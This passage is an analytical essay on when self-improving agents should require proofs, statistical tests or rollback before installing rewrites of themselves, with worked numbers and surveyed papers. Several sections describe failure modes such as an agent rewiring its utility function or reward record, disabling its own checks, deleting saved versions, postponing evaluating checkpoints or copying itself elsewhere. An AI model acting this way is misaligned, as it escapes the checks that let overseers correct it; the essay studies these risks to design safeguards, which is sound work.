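The depot agent could use this to learn when to give up. Suppose one hypothesis recommends stopping after ten hours, with a promised reward of 0.6, and another recommends continuing, with a promised reward of 0.8. The second wins the auction, but if it keeps earning only 0.5, it runs out of money and can no longer outbid the first. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even a poor one gets another chance from time to time. If some option reliably yields a reward of at least a certain amount,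 and the agent can identify that option efficiently, the agent's average reward will be at least that much in the long run.

This takes only slightly more computing than the hypotheses themselves, so it is far more practical than logical induction. But an agent could make a million bad decisions and still meet the standard if it chose well from then on. The depot agent might consider only 50 new planners in its lifetime, so it could meet the standard even if it decided badly on all of them. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that a theory of how an agent can best use, say, 10 hours of computing on any given problem "cannot exist".

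Using their method to choose rewrites is also risky. A hypothesis that recommends installing unproved planners and promises a reward of 1 will win auctions until it has failed often enough, and a single failure might damage the agent's own checks. The theory leaves out that damage because the agent is meant to maximise only the reward from the present decision.

Before a deadline, a record of similar searches is more useful than either theory. If 40 past searches were still running after ten hours and 12 of them later succeeded, the agent can estimate that a new search still running at ten hours has a 30 per cent chance of success, give or take about 14 percentage points. This estimate holds only if the new search is like the old ones, so an agent that has just rewritten its prover may have to start a new record.

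## When does requiring a proof defeat its own purpose?

A proof requirement defeats its own purpose when it leaves the agent worse off than a weaker requirement would. This can happen even if every proof is correct and every approved rewrite is an improvement, because the agent may lose more during the search than it gains afterwards.

### How long can a proof take and still pay?

A simple model shows where the balance lies. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

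Suppose an agent will run for *T* steps and earns *r*<sub>0</sub> for each step it gives to its default policy. A proof takes *S* search steps. The agent's time share for searching is *f*, so it finds the proof at step *S*/*f*. It then stops searching, installs the rewrite and earns *r*<sub>1</sub> per step. The search takes *S* steps away from the default policy, which loses *r*<sub>0</sub>*S*. The rewrite then adds *r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub> to each of the remaining *T* − *S*/*f* steps. Searching therefore pays if and only if

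(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub>)(*T* − *S*/*f*) > *r*<sub>0</sub>*S*

Let *T* be 1,000, *r*<sub>0</sub> be 1, *r*<sub>1</sub> be 1.2 and *f* be 0.5. A proof that needs 100 search steps arrives at step 200. The agent loses 100 during the search and gains 0.2 on each of the next 800 steps, so it ends up 60 ahead. It breaks even if the proof needs about 143 search steps. If the proof needs more, the agent would have done better to ignore the new planner, even though that planner is 20 per cent better.

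The break-even point depends on the size of the improvement and on the time share. These are the largest numbers of search steps that are worth spending in a life of 1,000 steps:

| Improvement in earnings | Time share 0.1 | Time share 0.5 | Time share 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 67 | 143 | 164 |
| 100% | 91 | 333 | 474 |

Giving proof search only a small share of the agent's time can be the worst choice, even though it looks cautious. With a share of 0.1, the agent completes the 100 search steps needed to find the proof at step 1,000, just as its life ends. It has lost 100 steps of ordinary work and has no time left to use the proof.

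The model assumes that earnings fall in proportion to the steps the agent takes away from its default policy. At the depot, the old planner needs eight minutes in every ten, so a time share of up to 0.2 uses only idle time and doesn't reduce earnings. Above 0.2, the lists start to run late and the agent may lose nearly all its earnings.

So far the agent has been certain that a proof exists. Now suppose the chance that one exists is *p*, and that finding it would take 100 search steps. If there is no proof and the agent never gives up, it spends half its life searching and loses 500. The search is then worth starting only if the expected gain, 60*p*, is more than the expected loss, 500(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above about 0.89. If the agent gives up after 100 steps, a failed search loses only 100, and *p* only has to be above 0.625.

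With *p* at 0.75, the same gate makes one agent worse off and the other better off only because their stopping rules differ. The cut-off also has to be in roughly the right place. An agent that gives up after 99 search steps never finds the proof, and one that allows itself 200 steps to be safe needs *p* to be above 0.77.

### Four ways for a gate to fail

The search for a proof can use up the agent's life. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), a technical report that Schmidhuber himself co-wrote, makes this objection to the Gödel machine. It argues that finding suitable rewrites requires either very powerful axioms, and so great foresight from the programmer, or a search that probably takes too much computation to be practical. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016) objects that researchers usually start with a candidate rewrite and ask only whether the agent can prove it good,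 which leaves out how the agent came up with it. In the model, *S* should include the work of finding a candidate as well as proving it good. Learned provers have made *S* much smaller for many statements about code since 2013, so the objection is weaker than it was, but it still applies to rewrites whose value depends on the outside world.

A proof can also arrive too late to be useful, as when the agent proves at 8.25pm that it should have left for the supermarket. If a rewrite is useful only during the first 150 steps, a proof found at step 200 is useless, whether the agent runs for 1,000 steps or a million. A designer can reduce this risk by putting responses to likely emergencies into the default policy.

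Some improvements have no proof, so a faster prover only reaches the cut-off sooner. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, doubts that this matters much in practice. The universe can hold at most about 10<sup>120</sup> bits, so an agent could in principle reason about it with a finite theory in which every question has an answer. Hibbard considers limited speed and memory, and inaccurate models of the environment, more serious problems. The logical point is fair, but it doesn't make requiring a proof practical, because an agent that replaces an unprovable statement with an enormous finite calculation will run out of time.

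Finally, the gate can block a rewrite that would have shortened the search. Suppose the depot agent's current prover needs 300 search steps to justify the new planner, and a better prover would need only 30. If the agent could install the better prover without a proof, it would end up 158 ahead. But the gate also covers the prover, and proving that the better one is an improvement takes 200 steps. The agent then needs 230 steps in all and ends up 122 behind. With the old prover it would end up 220 behind, so its best choice is not to search at all.

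This last failure is the easiest to avoid, because a good checker rejects false proofs even if the prover is bad. A designer could let the agent change its prover freely, provided that the prover can't write to the checker, the axioms or the rest of the program. A bad prover could then only waste search time. Schmidhuber allows a little of this. A proof technique may temporarily change the probabilities that guide the rest of its own search, but permanent changes to the searcher still need a proof.

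### Is the cost of searching already in the utility function?

Schmidhuber responds to worries about time by pointing out that the Gödel machine's utility function already accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, but this resolves those worries less fully than it seems to.

Suppose the proof for the new planner takes 400 search steps and arrives at step 800. The target theorem is true, because from step 800 onwards the agent does better to install the planner than to search further. It gains 0.2 on each of the last 200 steps, or 40 in total, but it has lost 400 steps of ordinary work, so it finishes 360 behind an agent that never searched. Utility in this design accounts for time spent on future searching, but the target theorem can't reflect the 400 lost steps because they are already in the past by step 800, whichever option the agent chooses.

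Schmidhuber writes that once the machine has made a useful rewrite after some initial fraction of its lifetime, the large constants in its first search "need not be an issue any more". In the model, if the search takes half the agent's time, a proof of a 20 per cent improvement must arrive within the first 29 per cent of the agent's life for the search to be worthwhile, and a proof of a 1 per cent improvement within the first 2 per cent.

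Before the first rewrite, the designer's choices determine how much the agent loses. Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* says that practical Gödel machines will probably need "a thoughtful choice of the initial axioms and the initial proof searcher". The time share and the cut-off need as much thought. If the designer writes a cut-off into the initial program, the machine gives up by default and needs no proof to do so. It can then achieve a net gain, but because of the designer's choice, in which its utility function played no part.

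If the designer leaves out the cut-off, the agent can stop searching for proofs only by rewriting itself, and every rewrite requires a proof. An agent that is losing utility by searching therefore has to search for another proof before it may stop.

### What would the agent have to prove in order to stop?

To prove that it should stop searching, the agent has to show that searching further would earn it less than stopping. Suppose it has 400 steps left, still with a time share of one half, and its axioms imply that no program can earn more than 1.2 per step. If it stops searching, it earns 400. If it continues and the next useful proof is *d* search steps away, the break-even condition applies again, with *d* in place of *S* and 400 in place of *T*. Stopping is certain to be better only if *d* is more than about 57, so the agent must prove that its searcher will find nothing useful in the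 next 57 search steps.

The agent can find out by running those search steps, but this takes 114 steps of its life. With 286 left, it needs to know the same thing about the next 41 search steps. However long it searches, it always needs to know this about a number of further search steps equal to a seventh of its remaining life.

A person in this position would reason that 300 fruitless steps make success in the next 57 unlikely. This sensible reasoning is hard to turn into a proof because the probabilities in a Gödel machine's utility function describe the environment. What the searcher will find next depends mostly on its own code and memory, so the machine's axioms treat the result as already fixed, even though the machine hasn't computed it yet. Someone would have to add axioms about how often similar searches succeed, and the agent would have to trust them without proof.

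Hibbard makes a similar point about an agent estimating whether more computing power would help. It can't use its present resources to calculate what it would do with greater ones, because "the environment will not wait" while it runs a slow simulation. He proposes that the agent learn from its own history how value depends on resources. His example is chess, where a program's rating rises with search depth regularly enough to predict how strong an improved program will be before anyone builds it. The depot agent could similarly learn how much its searches usually find, which would give it a good estimate but not the proof that a proof gate requires.

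The agent also can't rule out a case that Fallenstein and Soares describe, in which the axioms are inconsistent and a contradiction happens to lead the searcher to install the best possible program. This is an absurd reason to keep searching, but the agent has to rule it out before it can prove that stopping is better.

Schmidhuber's lever example avoids these problems. If pressing a lever at every step earns the most that any program can earn, nothing the searcher finds could improve on it, not even a contradiction found by luck. The agent therefore needs to know this fact about its environment, but almost nothing about its own searches.

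Simple speed-ups, such as doubling the speed of the proof searcher, are nearly as easy. But if there are no useful proofs left to find, a faster search gains the agent nothing, and the time spent installing it is wasted. To prove that the speed-up is a strict improvement, the agent would first have to prove that a useful proof remains. It can avoid this by keeping the search at its old pace and giving the freed steps to the default policy. If the whole searcher runs twice as fast, the default policy gets three quarters of the steps instead of half, and the agent earns 0.75 per step instead of 0.5 even if it never finds another proof. It still has to rule out that it was about to make a major discovery when it paused to install the change, but this concerns a few steps and not its whole future.

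Changing the time share is much harder to justify, although Schmidhuber lists it among the simplest rewrites. If the depot agent's proof is 100 search steps away when it starts, lowering the share from 0.5 to 0.25 delays the proof from step 200 to step 400 and cuts the gain from 60 to 20. If there is no proof and no cut-off, the same change saves 250. The agent can't tell whether the change is good without knowing what its search will find. More generally, proving any target theorem requires proving that all later rewrites will remain beneficial, which *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* calls "extremely hard indeed".

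### When is a slow proof still worth waiting for?

So far, the only alternative to searching for a proof has been to keep the old program. An agent without a gate could also install the new program immediately, and the case for the gate depends on what happens if that goes wrong. Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off between wrong acceptances, missed improvements and the resources used for verification. The model includes only the last two, so it needs a term for the harm from wrong acceptances.

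Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the new planner is bad. A bad planner brings no gain and does harm *H*, measured in the same units as earnings. A good one raises earnings from 1 to 1.2, and has a proof that takes 100 search steps. The agent can install the planner now, or search for 100 steps with a time share of one half and install it only if it finds the proof. Compared with keeping the old planner, the average results are:

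| Harm from a bad planner, *H* | Install now | Prove first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 170 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 44 |
| 1,360 | 44 | 44 |
| 5,000 | −320 | 44 |

Searching for a proof first lowers the average result by 136 but avoids a 10 per cent chance of losing *H*, so it is better when *H* is above 1,360. The old planner earns only 1,000 over the agent's whole life, so requiring a proof isn't worthwhile here if the worst a bad planner can do is ruin the agent's own earnings. It becomes worthwhile if the planner could also do serious damage to something else, such as by sending a van on to a closed bridge.

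If people can quickly notice and undo a mistake, *H* is small. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, for example, an experimental system learned to conduct an interview about recycling by watching two people for about 20 hours, then played either role without errors, while continually adding and removing small pieces of its own code. It needed no proofs because it could learn from experience which pieces worked, and a bad one would probably have caused nothing worse than an awkward interview. We can learn little from its success about rewrites that could disable an agent's own safeguards.

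Irreversible harm is different because it grows with the time that remains. If a bad rewrite does permanent damage, the proof is worth waiting for in a life of 1,000 steps only when the damage exceeds 1.36 per step. In a life of 10,000 steps, the threshold falls to 0.136 per step, because the proof takes no longer to find and the damage lasts ten times as long. A longer life also gives the agent more time to benefit from the rewrite after finding the proof.

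Requiring a proof is worthwhile at a lower level of harm when one proof covers many rewrites. The agent might make ten smaller changes that together raise earnings by the same amount, each with its own 10 per cent chance of doing harm *H*. If one proof lets it recognise the good ones, the threshold for *H* falls from 1,360 to 136.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) makes the strongest published case for a gate that never accepts unsafe changes. It compares this gate with one that sometimes does, when an agent proposes a million changes. The fallible gate's chances of accepting an unsafe change may add up to no more than 1 over the whole run. To stay within that limit, it has to be so strict that it accepts at most about 87 safe changes, while the gate that never accepts unsafe changes accepts about 500,000.

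The gap depends heavily on how well the error-prone gate separates safe changes from unsafe ones. The figure of 87 applies when the average scores of the two groups are one standard deviation apart. Scrivens's formula gives about 40,000 at three standard deviations and nearly 600,000 at five, which is more than the error-free gate accepts. But Scrivens reports separations of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in three physical systems, so a test that good may be hard to find. Scrivens also acknowledges that an error-prone gate may be adequate for a hundred changes or fewer if the agent can tolerate some risk.

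The error-free gate is fast because it doesn't search for a new proof each time. Someone first shows that a controller, such as one that steers a robot, always stays at least a distance *m* from any obstacle, and that changing the controller's parameters by one unit moves its path by at most *L*. Any change smaller than *m*/*L* is then safe, so the gate only has to measure the size of each change. If *m* is 2 metres and *L* is 4 metres per unit, it accepts every change smaller than half a unit.

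However, the gate rejects every change outside that range. Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model, and counted a change as safe if the model's predictions stayed above a set quality. All 50 changes tested inside the range were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. The value of *L* in this test was an estimate with a safety margin, not a proved limit. The figure of 500,000 also counts safe changes whether or not they are useful, and an agent could accept that many without moving far from where it started.

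A good default policy also limits what the agent loses when it finds no proof. If the new planner would raise earnings by only 5 per cent, looking for the proof isn't worthwhile, and an agent that keeps the old planner gives up at most 45 on average. The proof requirement then works as a ban on rewrites, but the agent loses little as long as it doesn't waste time searching. Fallenstein and Soares suggest that a designer who can't write a good fallback can start with "do nothing", which is at least unlikely to destroy the world. Doing nothing is fine for an agent that nobody depends on yet, but at the depot it would mean that no vans go out.

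All of this assumes that the proof rules out the harm. But proofs about an agent's environment depend on assumptions about how likely different observations are, as Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out, and a bad rewrite can have a valid proof if those assumptions are wrong. Suppose half of the bad planners in the example would pass the proof requirement for this reason. Waiting for the proof is then never the best choice. The agent does better to install the planner immediately if *H* is below 1,800, and to keep the old one if *H* is above 1,800. With these numbers, the proof has to exclude about three quarters of the bad planners before waiting is the best choice for some value of *H*.

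## What can replace a proof when there is no time to find one?

An agent that can't wait for a proof can test a rewrite before installing it, or install it and undo it if it works badly. Both methods let some mistakes through, so a designer needs to know whether small mistakes stay small in an agent that keeps changing itself.

### Why small mistakes can grow

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied an agent that makes no such mistakes. At each step it chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. They conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates how each modification will change its later behaviour and judges the results by its present utility function.

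In one example of a failure, a chess agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it judged the future by the new function, it would make the switch and stop trying to win. A perfectly rational agent judges by its present function and leaves the bug alone, because the switch would only lead to lost games. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code without changing what the code does.

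An agent that is short of time can't always find the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, therefore consider four imperfections. The agent may:

- choose actions that are slightly worse than the best one;
- have a slightly wrong utility function;
- have slightly wrong beliefs about its environment;
- care too little about later rewards.

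Only the first of these can make a self-modifying agent steadily worse, because the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose a reward at the next step counts for only γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is less than 1. At the start, the agent then multiplies a loss at step *t* by γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>. If its choices can fall short of the best by up to ε in total, it may install a successor that loses ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup> from step *t* onwards. With rewards of at most 1 per step, this loss can grow until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), which is all the agent could have earned.

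If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the most the agent can earn from any step onwards is 10. Its possible loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and the full 10 by step 67. If γ is 0.99, the agent can still lose everything, but it takes more than 900 steps.

The other three imperfections also reduce utility, but the loss doesn't grow over time. With γ at 0.9, an agent whose utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step loses at most 0.2, whichever step the loss is measured from. The agent still chooses perfectly according to its slightly wrong utility function, so it never installs a successor that it considers worse.

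These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. They don't expect every imperfect agent to do this badly. But their result means that a small error at the start doesn't guarantee small errors later, so a designer who gives up proofs needs some limit that covers the whole series of rewrites.

### A budget for wrong acceptances

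Wu and colleagues provide such a limit in their Statistical Gödel Machines. For each rewrite, the system goes through four steps:

1. It develops a candidate, using any method and any development data.
2. It freezes the candidate and reserves part of a fixed error budget for this attempt.
3. It compares the candidate with the current program on newly drawn test cases.
4. It installs the candidate only if such good results would be very unlikely from a program that was no better. "Very unlikely" means a probability no higher than the reserved allowance.

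Each attempt uses up its share of the total allowed chance of error, even if it fails. If the total is 5 per cent, for instance, attempt number *k* can have a share of 5/(*k*(*k* + 1)) per cent. That is 2.5 per cent for the first attempt, 0.83 for the second and 0.42 for the third, and the sum never exceeds 5. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so the chance that the agent ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5 per cent, however many attempts it makes.

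The certificate shows only that the candidate has a higher average score on a chosen kind of test. A Gödel machine's target theorem is much stronger, because it states that installing the candidate is better than searching further. A candidate with a higher average can still cause a rare disaster, and Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses. The agent must also have no way to change the test, the test data or the record of how much of the budget it has used.

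### How many comparisons does a certificate take?

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the average of many independent results is likely to be from the true average. Suppose each program gets a score between 0 and 1 on each test case, so the difference between the two scores is between −1 and 1. If the candidate's average lead over *n* cases is *d*, the agent can accept it with an error chance of at most α when

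*n* > 2 ln(1/α) / *d*<sup>2</sup>

For an observed lead of 5 percentage points and an error chance of 1 per cent, this is 2 × 4.605/0.0025, or about 3,700 comparisons. A lead of 1 point takes 25 times as many, about 92,000.

The agent needs even more comparisons if the 1 per cent has to cover all its attempts together. Suppose it gives half of the 1 per cent to the first attempt, a quarter to the second, and so on. With an observed lead of 5 points, the first attempt then takes about 4,200 comparisons, the tenth about 9,200 and the hundredth about 59,000. If attempt *k* instead gets the 1 per cent divided by *k*(*k* + 1), the tenth takes about 7,400 and the hundredth about 11,000.

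If a candidate's true lead is 5 points, its measured lead will be smaller than that about half the time, so 3,700 comparisons give it only about an even chance of passing. About 10,700 comparisons are enough for a 90 per cent chance, according to a formula from Wu and colleagues.

For the depot agent, testing can take far longer than a proof. Each comparison takes ten minutes, eight for the old planner and two for the new one, so 3,700 comparisons take more than 25 days. The proof that both planners return the same routes takes about an hour. Testing works better when the gain is large and each trial is quick. If the new planner led by 50 points, 37 comparisons would be enough, and they would take about six hours.

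The agent can often stop sooner with a test that lets it check the results as they arrive. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't allow this, because an agent that looks again after every comparison has many chances to be misled by luck. Wu and colleagues use a method based on betting. For example, a gambler might start with $1 and bet a fifth of their money on the candidate before each comparison. A clear win multiplies the money by 1.2, a clear loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the current program, the gambler can't expect to make money, and has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching $100. The agent can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the gambler has $100. A candidate that clearly wins every comparison reaches that point after only 26 comparisons.

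### What the extra testing gained

Wu and colleagues tried several rules on a program that estimates areas under curves and can change its own settings. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. The goal was to solve as many as possible of 36 problems to a given accuracy:

| Rule | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Problems solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
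| Eight quick comparisons | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Quick comparisons, then a 5% test each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Quick comparisons, then a shared 5% budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The quick comparisons alone gave most of the benefit, but a harmful change got through in three quarters of the runs. The full certificate added less than 2 percentage points and took about nine times as many comparisons. When the problems required greater accuracy, the quick comparisons led to no wrong acceptances, and the additional tests brought no further benefit.

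In a second set of simulations, with noisier results, sharing one budget across all attempts cut the proportion of runs with a wrong acceptance from nearly 4 per cent to 0.2 per cent or less. But almost all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and the agent also missed real improvements. In one setting where no change improved utility by more than 0.1, the agent accepted 0.32 useful changes per run with the shared budget, compared with 1.30 when each test had its own 5 per cent allowance. Some of this loss came from the betting rule used, which was poor at detecting small gains. A strict budget is therefore useful mainly when a wrong acceptance does serious harm.

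They also trained an image classifier that could adopt new versions of itself. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate over 25,000 comparisons, and the system installed it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but was no better on the new test cases, so the system kept the version it had. Each set of comparisons took about half a minute and the training took over four hours, so skipping the test would have saved the agent almost no time.

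The guarantee holds only while the test cases represent the agent's work, and a rewrite can change that work. If the depot gets its lists sooner, it may start accepting later orders, which would make the old lists a poor test of the next planner. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds this kind of error budget into a larger agent and tries to correct for such shifts. The statistical methods are established, but Sengupta calls their combination in an agent that writes its own proposals one that "we do not prove safe".

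### What an average can hide

A rising average can also conceal a serious loss on one kind of task. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) tested a language-model system that repeatedly edited its own prompt for several kinds of reasoning problem. When the system checked only its average performance, it got much worse at one kind of problem at some point in 13 of 30 runs while the average rose. The loss never showed in the final prompt's performance, so someone who tested only the finished system would have missed it, though users would have noticed it if the system had been in service throughout.

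Checking each kind of task separately helps only if the agent compares its scores with those of the right version. Suppose the depot agent lets each rewrite lower its score on harbour deliveries by up to 2 points relative to the current planner. Ten rewrites can then lower the score by 20 points, although each passes the check. If the agent always compares with the original planner, the total loss can't exceed 2 points plus the measurement error. Hamm and Zhang found no lost category in 30 runs when the system compared each category's score with its starting score or its best score so far. The drawback is that the agent accepts fewer changes.

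Test results can also become less informative as the agent grows more flexible. Suppose the depot agent predicts from a parcel's weight whether it will arrive late. A simple rule predicts that only parcels above a certain weight will be late. A more flexible rule can switch between "late" and "on time" at several weights. With nine switches, the agent can match any record of ten parcels with different weights, so a perfect match is no evidence about the eleventh. If the agent adds another switch whenever the fit improves, its rules may always be too flexible for its data.

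*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the exact condition for avoiding this. The capacity of a set of rules is the largest number of examples the rules can match whatever the right answers are. The rules with up to nine switches have a capacity of ten. An ordinary learner with limited capacity has a guarantee that, with enough data from any unchanging source, it will probably do almost as well as the best rule available to it. A self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if all the rules it could ever reach, taken together, have limited capacity. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because many simple versions may together match anything.

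Requiring a proof doesn't solve this by itself. In one model, the agent changes itself only after proving that its immediate utility will rise. If its utility function rewards both a good fit to the present data and greater capacity, it can keep making proven improvements until it loses the guarantee.

Their remedy is to fix a limit on capacity in advance and require each new version to do better on separate data by a set margin. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least some amount τ, which limits the number of changes. If the error rate starts at 30 per cent, the best possible rate is 10 per cent and τ is 1 percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

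This works only if the agent can't weaken the two requirements. It is also hard to apply to an agent with many tools and a large memory, because nobody has a good general way to measure such a system's capacity. An agent that exceeds the limit loses a reason to expect that learning will succeed. It may still learn well, as large neural networks often do without this kind of guarantee.

### Systems that rely on benchmark scores

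*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes and repairs software. It rewrites the code around a fixed language model without requiring a proof that a change is an improvement. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an earlier version, has it edit a copy of itself, and tests the copy on programming tasks. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects.

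The system saves time by testing in stages. Every new version gets 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code get 50 more. Only a version that solves over 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two gets another 140. A score of 50 per cent on 60 tasks is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, so the early stages can detect only large gains. Even so, a run took about two weeks.

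The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps versions that perform worse than their predecessors, provided they can still edit code. Two ancestors of the best final agent scored lower than the versions they came from. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both, and the system might never have found their successful descendants. The system could keep them because they were working on test problems in an isolated environment. A depot that installs a worse planner in the hope of a better one later will get late lists in the meantime.

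Programming tasks can't reveal faults that don't affect programming. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety or robustness, repeated self-modification could make these worse from one generation to the next. They checked the new agents by hand for harmful behaviour and found none, but the score didn't include this check.

An agent's present score is also a weak predictor of how good its later versions will be. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.29 between the two in the Darwin Gödel Machine on 60 SWE-bench tasks, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper's own system pools the results of each agent and all its descendants. If an agent solves 4 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 14 of 20, its pooled score is 60 per cent. This kind of score had a correlation of 0.78 with later success.

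With 800 task evaluations each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7 per cent of the 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 53.3 per cent, a difference of only two tasks. The saving in time is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours of processor time, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that an agent with perfect knowledge of how its descendants would perform could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. But the proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that the agent can repeat trials under the same conditions, and that finding proofs takes no time. None of these assumptions holds for the depot agent, which earns its reward while it works. It also has to produce descendants before it can learn from them.

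In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) try to predict which edits will be good before running them. A simple formula combines the score of the version being edited with eight numbers that summarise the edit's text. The agent then tests only the most promising of eight proposed edits.

To fit the formula, the method first has to test 96 edits on 16 problems, four times each. This takes 6,144 of the 8,496 evaluations in a run on one benchmark, or 72 per cent. The predictions are still weak, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. With the language model GPT-4o, the final agents solved 87.0 per cent of new problems, compared with 85.1 per cent for the Huxley-Gödel method given the same number of evaluations. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 86.6 and 86.5 per cent. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. Such a formula can help an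 agent decide what to test next, but it can't replace the test because it doesn't measure what the edited program does.

### Installing first and undoing later

An agent can also skip separate tests and judge a rewrite by what happens after installing it. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes the success-story algorithm, which does this. Before each change, the algorithm saves what the agent needs to restore its old policy. At occasional checkpoints, it compares the average reward per hour since the latest change with the average since the change before that. If the latest average isn't higher, the algorithm undoes the latest change and repeats the comparison for the previous one.

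Suppose the depot agent makes change A after 100 hours and change B after 200. Its total reward is 100 when it makes A, 220 when it makes B, and 330 at a checkpoint after 300 hours. It has earned 1.10 per hour since B, which is less than the 1.15 per hour since A, so it undoes B. It keeps A because 1.15 is higher than the 330/300 = 1.10 per hour it has earned since it started.

The clock never stops or resets, so time spent learning or searching lowers the averages like any other lost time. An early change also gets credit for later changes it made possible. The agent doesn't need a model of its environment or a set of test problems, and it continues its ordinary work during the trial.

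But the agent has only one history to learn from. The algorithm may undo a good planner if B coincided with a week of roadworks, or keep a bad one because the week was quiet. Changes that survive face the same comparison at later checkpoints, so the agent can still undo a bad planner it kept. Schmidhuber and colleagues don't guarantee how quickly the agent will improve, or that it will find the best policy.

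If a bad planner loses 0.5 per hour and the agent removes it after 100 hours, the total loss is 50. This is far below the 1,360 at which waiting for a proof became worthwhile in the earlier break-even example.

### When a change can't be undone

Restoring the old program doesn't undo what happened while the new one was running. If a van has already driven on to a broken bridge, or yesterday's medicine wasn't delivered, restoring the program won't change that. Similarly, Wu and colleagues point out that even when people can easily restore software, the agent has still used up resources and may have missed opportunities that won't return.

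A rewrite can also prevent the agent from undoing it, for example by deleting the saved versions, stopping the checkpoints or changing how the agent records its rewards. The success-story algorithm lets the agent's policy influence when checkpoints happen, so a bad change could keep postponing the checkpoint that would evaluate it. If the chess agent's bug also let it record a reward of 1 at every step, its reward rate would rise and the algorithm would keep the change.

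A designer can reduce these risks by keeping the saved versions, the clock and the reward record where the agent can't alter them. Someone also has to notice the fault in time. If the new version has already copied itself to other computers, restoring the original machine leaves the copies running. The agent therefore needs its evidence before it installs a rewrite that could copy itself. If it doesn't have time for either a proof or enough tests, it has to keep the old program.

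## Which stopping rules are both safe and tractable?

A stopping rule is safe if it limits the likelihood or severity of harm from what the agent does after it stops deliberating. It is tractable if applying it takes little computation compared with the deliberation it controls. For example, a tractable rule might take a minute to apply when the agent is deciding whether to search for another hour.

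### What the agent does when it stops

A stopping rule is only as safe as its fallback, which is what the agent does when it runs out of time. Suppose two depot agents both stop searching for a proof after ten hours. One keeps its old planner, and the other installs the new planner anyway. The stopping rule is the same, but the second agent may have installed a planner that disables its own checks.

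When an agent behind a proof gate stops searching without a proof, it usually keeps the last approved program. This is safe if that program will keep working as well as it does now, because the agent loses only the search time and the possible improvement. But suppose the agent plans routes for vans, and its old planner keeps sending them across a harbour bridge that closed at noon. The harm grows while the agent looks for a proof that a corrected planner is better, and it continues if the agent gives up and keeps the old planner. A safer fallback would hold the harbour vans in the yard, but the designer would have to provide for this before the bridge closed.

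*Computationally-Optimal Real-Resource Strategies for Independent, Uninterruptible Methods* (Einav and Fehling, 2013) includes the harm from doing nothing in its model. In its example, an explosive gas is leaking into a space station. The station's computer can simulate several responses, such as sealing off a section or neutralising the gas, but the gas builds up during each simulation. Doing nothing is one of the options and has its own expected harm, so the computer can compare every response with it.

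The fallback matters even more when an agent often runs out of time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on three games that continue while the model reasons. If the model has no move ready, the game makes a default one. In Snake, the snake goes straight by default, which is harmless in the open but fatal in front of a wall. An agent that finished each plan before acting scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per game step, and 0.05 with 4,000.

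Another agent in the same tests used two models. One planned without interruption, while the other used the last part of each step to choose a move, based on the latest position and whatever the first model had written so far. This agent's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 because it usually had a better move than the default.

### Fixed budgets

The simplest rule sets a time limit before deliberation starts, and the agent needs only a clock to apply it. A designer can calculate the average utility of stopping at each possible time and pick the best. According to *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001), a fixed limit works well when there is little uncertainty about how quickly the answer will improve or how urgent it will become.

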